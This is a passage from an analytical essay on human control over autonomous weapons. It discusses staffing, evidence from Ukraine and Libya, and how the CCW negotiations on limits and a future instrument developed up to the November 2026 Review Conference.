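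They also recommend having more than one supervisor, so that different people can watch the targets, the surroundings and the weapon itself. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots, proposed a formula for the number of people needed:

Humans = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people, and ten such drones would need 21. Too few people may miss errors, while too many coordinate badly and expose more operators to danger. The formula is a rough guide to staffing and does not show that control is adequate, since even 21 people cannot deliberate about a strike if they have only two seconds. Armies may also turn to machines because they lack people. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes an outnumbered Ukraine where machines increasingly hold the front line.

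### Evidence from current wars

In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) reviewed open-source evidence on air-defence systems, loitering munitions and software that helps people choose targets. People remain formally involved in all three, but air-defence operators have become passive supervisors who often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise force. The anti-personnel loitering munitions in the review can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours. Many loitering munitions appear to have a latent ability to attack without human approval.

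It can be hard to tell whether anyone used that ability. As Bode recounts, a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used a Kargu-2 drone in an autonomous attack in 2020. The manufacturer replied that an operator carries out the whole mission, although it had earlier advertised an autonomous mode. The drone's specifications are not enough to establish whether anyone supervised the attack, because that depends on what people did at the time.

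In Ukraine, jamming has encouraged two opposite responses. One is to keep the operator's link to the drone but run it through a fibre-optic cable, which has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The other response is to make the drone less dependent on the link. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) describes growing use of AI-guided drones, against which jamming may lose its effect. Such a drone comes closer to being an AWS if its software finds the target as well as following it. According to *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, AI helps drones recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

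In Мартищенко's Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, already without an operator"), a soldier says that you may not even see a target that the AI has spotted from a kilometre away and marked with a square. Unless the picture becomes clear before the strike, an operator who approves that square is relying on the software's judgement, and approval could turn into rubber-stamping. Press accounts like this one describe how crews work, but not how often they catch a wrong target.

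### Assessment and responsibility

After an attack, users assess its effects and draw lessons for the next one. This may be difficult even with an ordinary weapon. In a post on the ICRC's blog, researcher Merel Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Others have already approved the target, estimated the civilian harm and recommended the weapons. The pilot flies to the release area and presses a switch when the computer suggests it, without seeing the compound or making any legal analysis. Afterwards, the pilot may only be able to report where the bomb hit, and others have to collect more information.

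Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed across the military organisation, and that it is a mistake to judge it by the operator's last action. This is a fair description of the F-16 mission, so a pilot pressing a switch is a poor standard for the control an AWS needs. The comparison is limited, however, because someone in the F-16's chain of command had examined that particular compound, whereas an AWS may strike an object that nobody in the chain has specifically considered.

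Distributed control may also leave nobody answerable. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that commanders, programmers, manufacturers and weapon reviewers could each plead a limited role and point to the system's unpredictable behaviour. Prosecutors who had to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness might then be unable to convict anyone. New command software can divide the work further. *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026) describes an app that lets one operator assign targets to drone crews from a tablet. If a strike goes wrong, the operator may say the crew should have checked the target, and the crew may say it trusted the assignment.

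Bode proposes assigning specific people explicit goals across the whole life cycle. For the invented mission over the road, a commander could record who set the six-hour limit, who checked the traffic before activation, and who had the authority to end the flight when the link failed.

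## Writing the stages into international rules

An army can order its own people to carry out these duties, but other governments can hold it to them only if an international text contains them. Drafters must decide at which stage each measure applies and whether it is required or only recommended. The CCW talks between 2020 and 2026 were largely about those choices.

### The ICRC's position of 2021

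When the ICRC and SIPRI published their joint report in June 2020, the ICRC had not yet taken a view on whether limits on AWS should be new law, policy standards or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 it called for new law, recommending two prohibitions and a set of limits (ICRC 2021). One prohibition would cover AWS whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the other AWS that apply force to people. For all other AWS, states would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use. They would also require effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation.

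The limits closely match the three kinds of measure in the 2020 framework. The ban on anti-personnel weapons goes further, since Boulanin and colleagues had only thought that such weapons would probably need close supervision or full remote control. The position paper lists the 2020 report among the studies it draws on. But it also lists ten other ICRC papers and statements, and the ICRC had already proposed similar types of limit to states, so the joint report is one of several sources for the position.

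The ICRC argued in part that armed forces already observed such limits. In 2021 they mostly used AWS against objects such as missiles, ships and radars, for short periods and away from civilians, and an operator watched almost every weapon. Binding rules would preserve that practice. Without such rules, a software upgrade or a change of doctrine could turn many remote-controlled weapons into autonomous ones.

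Proponents of autonomous weapons reply that machines could follow the law better than people do. The ICRC thinks this is the wrong comparison, because people use autonomous weapons too. It would instead compare people who attack targets they chose with people who attack targets they did not specifically choose. The ICRC is right about who bears the legal duty, but its argument doesn't settle which attacks would kill fewer civilians. A frightened gunner with a chosen target could well kill more civilians than an autonomous weapon limited to a narrow target profile over open sea.

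### From proposals to a rolling text

The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records that the GGE met for ten days that year under a mandate from the CCW's December 2021 review conference. By then states were submitting complete drafts. Argentina, Costa Rica, the Philippines and others proposed a new CCW protocol in 2022. In 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and four other countries responded with draft articles that derived their prohibitions and measures from existing IHL. Both groups were willing to write down restrictions but disagreed about whether these would add anything to the law.

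Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the Group's agreed 2023 report, which covers limits on targets, duration and geographical scope as well as the life cycle. Russia and the United States both accepted the report, which included the categories that the ICRC's paper had set out two years earlier.

That November the CCW's member states told the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This wording let delegates argue over "must" and "should" without conceding that the result would be a treaty. The UN General Assembly meanwhile passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and 166 to 3 in December 2024. Russia voted against both. The votes show broad concern, but such resolutions are not binding and did not change the CCW's consensus rule.

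During the Group's second session of 2024, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version of 26 November 2024 and several revisions from 2025. The table compares the ICRC's 2021 wording with the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, on which the Group had found provisional consensus.

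| Subject | ICRC, May 2021 | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | For example, only "objects that are military objectives by nature" | "restrict their use to military objects" |
| Duration, area, scale | "limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use" | Limits that include "duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" |
| Environment | For example, only "where civilians or civilian objects are not present" | "a defined perimeter" |
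| Human–machine interaction | "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation" | Deactivation "in a timely manner and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself |
| Stage | "design and use" | "across the lifecycle of LAWS" |
| Control or judgement | "human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
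| Legal force | "new legally binding rules" | Mostly "should" for these measures, in a text of undecided status |

The December text preserves the weapon parameters well, and its limit on the number of engagements is more concrete than the ICRC's "scale". But it leaves out supervision, with no duty to watch a weapon in operation. Because the measure on deactivation uses "and/or", a munition that nobody can recall would satisfy it by destroying itself at the end of its flight. The anti-tank round that delegations examined in 2018, which its users cannot influence after release, would satisfy the measure.

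The measure also omits the "specific attack", the starting point of the 2020 report's analysis. "Context-appropriate" leaves open how much control is enough and who decides. A government that believes control accumulates over a weapon's life could read the phrase about the life cycle as support for its view. But another measure in the same draft keeps part of the duty with the user, because it requires the people responsible for using the weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects.

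The December draft has a separate section on the work that comes before an attack. States should conduct legal reviews, review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon finds and engages targets, test the weapon in realistic simulations, train its operators, and try to reduce automation bias. Another measure is listed with the rules on use but would limit design just as much, because it would stop a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human involvement, including through machine learning during operation.

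All this resembles the ICRC–SIPRI framework, but the rolling text does not cite that report or any other study. Some influence is plausible, since the ICRC took part in the Group throughout. The text may also have other sources. India told delegates in September 2026 that the agreed elements build on the eleven guiding principles of 2019.

### Moving a requirement from one stage to another

Much can depend on where a requirement is placed, as the debate over predictability, traceability and reliability shows. When delegates discussed the December draft in January 2026, some complained that agreed language on these qualities was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, wanted the language restored among the rules on use or, failing that, in the life-cycle section. It also warned that simulations can only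 indicate how simpler weapons, whose behaviour follows fixed rules, will act.

The language returned in the life-cycle section. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which comments on the chair's draft report of July 2026, locates the requirements in paragraph 39, next to testing and evaluation. This makes them mainly a matter for engineers and testers. Paragraph 32 still separately prohibited users from employing an AWS if they could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. The ICRC reads the two paragraphs together. This is reasonable because a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of a weapon that testers found erratic.

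The July draft dropped the restriction on targets, which the December text had worded as "military objects". The ICRC wanted it restored with the stricter wording "military objectives by nature". This would rule out targeting a civilian bus carrying troops, which may be back on its ordinary route by the time the weapon strikes. The December wording arguably allowed the bus as a target. The ICRC also asked for a ban on AWS that target people, which the July draft lacked. Even so, it called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and urged states to keep the level of detail in the paragraph on human judgement and control.

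SIPRI was working on the early stages. In March 2026, Netta Goussac, one of the 2020 report's four authors, presented a SIPRI briefing for delegates on buying military AI. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the briefing among the events around the GGE session. The briefing note describes procurement as the phase when officials specify the requirements for human–machine interaction.

### The text of September 2026

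The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story published by Geo News, described the report as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

Earlier that day, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record, the chair explained that the agreed characterisation of an AWS depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If the people planning an attack have picked out a particular formation, they have selected the targets. If they have specified only a class of targets, and the system determines which objects in that class to engage, the weapon is an AWS. This settles the case of the commander with a tank profile and a valley, and it makes it harder for a government to escape the rules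 by redescribing a weapon's purpose.

The wording on control changed as well. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after, the American delegate praises the paragraphs on "control and human judgment". The December draft had put "human" first, so that it applied to both nouns, but in the new order it may apply only to judgement. Italy added that people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could mean a commander's limits on area and time, which Boulanin and colleagues would accept as part of control over an attack, or a programmer's code, which they would not accept as a substitute for it.

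Before the Group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The statement is reasonable on this point, since few experts would demand constant control of a ship's missile defences, but it does not name any phase at which control is indispensable.

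Türkiye's statement also shows that the wording on legal reviews had changed from "should" in December to "must" in September. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said it understands every "must" as referring to obligations a state already has. The change appears to strengthen control before deployment, but on Türkiye's reading it adds no duty for states that are not already required to conduct legal reviews.

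Several delegations regretted what the Group had taken out to reach agreement. France told the preparatory meeting that four subjects were missing and needed more expert work: legal review of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters, the technical details of testing, and the practical side of accountability. The December draft had addressed at least the first two directly. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental last-minute changes. The cuts therefore affected early control as well as control at the time of use, and left states that rely on national procedures for testing and review without an international standard for them.

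Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

### Existing law or new limits

By this point no major delegation openly rejected human control, but delegations disagreed about who should decide what form it takes. Russia told the preparatory meeting that control is important for compliance with IHL, but that each state should choose its own forms and methods. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. The United States wanted experts to spell out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. It proposed a multi-year mandate, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India asked for a forum for states to compare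 how they carry out the agreed elements at home, and warned against stigmatising new technology.

Life-cycle language fits these positions because a government can report on its reviews, tests and training without letting anyone else judge a particular attack. A serious argument for these positions is that specific limits can forbid attacks that IHL permits. For example, IHL allows an attack on a lorry while it carries enemy soldiers, but the ICRC's proposed restriction would prohibit using an AWS for that attack. The ICRC acknowledges that its additions would go beyond existing IHL. States that expect to fight with these weapons have reason to ask what they would give up, and rules for a fast-changing technology may become outdated.

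Austria answered that without common rules each country will develop its own interpretation, which could undermine the law they all invoke. South Africa found it hard to justify going back to general discussion after more than a decade. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument and was open to combining it with political commitments, but did not say which measures would belong in each. One division that would suit the stages would make the limits on use binding, because a breach can kill people the same day, and leave test methods and training to standards that experts can update.

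Support for negotiations grew quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states delivered a joint statement in September 2025 declaring themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

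The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. It had to decide what would follow the expert group's work. Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, had asked beforehand whether it would be another missed opportunity. On 18 November the ICRC warned states that they must act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". By then both the ICRC and campaigners were using the word "meaningful", but it does not occur in the December 2025 draft.

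*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), a newsletter article by a treaty supporter, gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all the proposal's operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Others wanted to limit the future text mainly to clarifying existing law.

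A compromise proposed on Friday afternoon called for a "framework protocol", a term that, according to Løvold, nobody seemed able to explain. The majority then made a series of concessions through the night. At about two in the morning the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the verb and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three the draft contained neither. The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

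Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), which carries the Reuters report of 21 November, confirms that states pledged to develop new rules within two years and left open whether these would be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A diplomat from a country that wanted binding rules called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

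Switzerland, which chaired the conference, took a more positive view. Its foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument as a significant step forward, in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). This is fair compared with 2023, when the experts had to formulate only "elements" of an instrument, because they now have to produce the instrument itself. Løvold's verdict of failure is also fair, measured against what most states had asked for. The adopted phrase does not require any prohibition or restriction, so a text containing only good practice for testing and training would satisfy it.

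Some observers and former officers told Reuters that states should be ready to leave the CCW, where any of the 128 parties can block a decision. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined it. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, had cautioned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, arguing that only the CCW brings together states with such different security interests and military technology.
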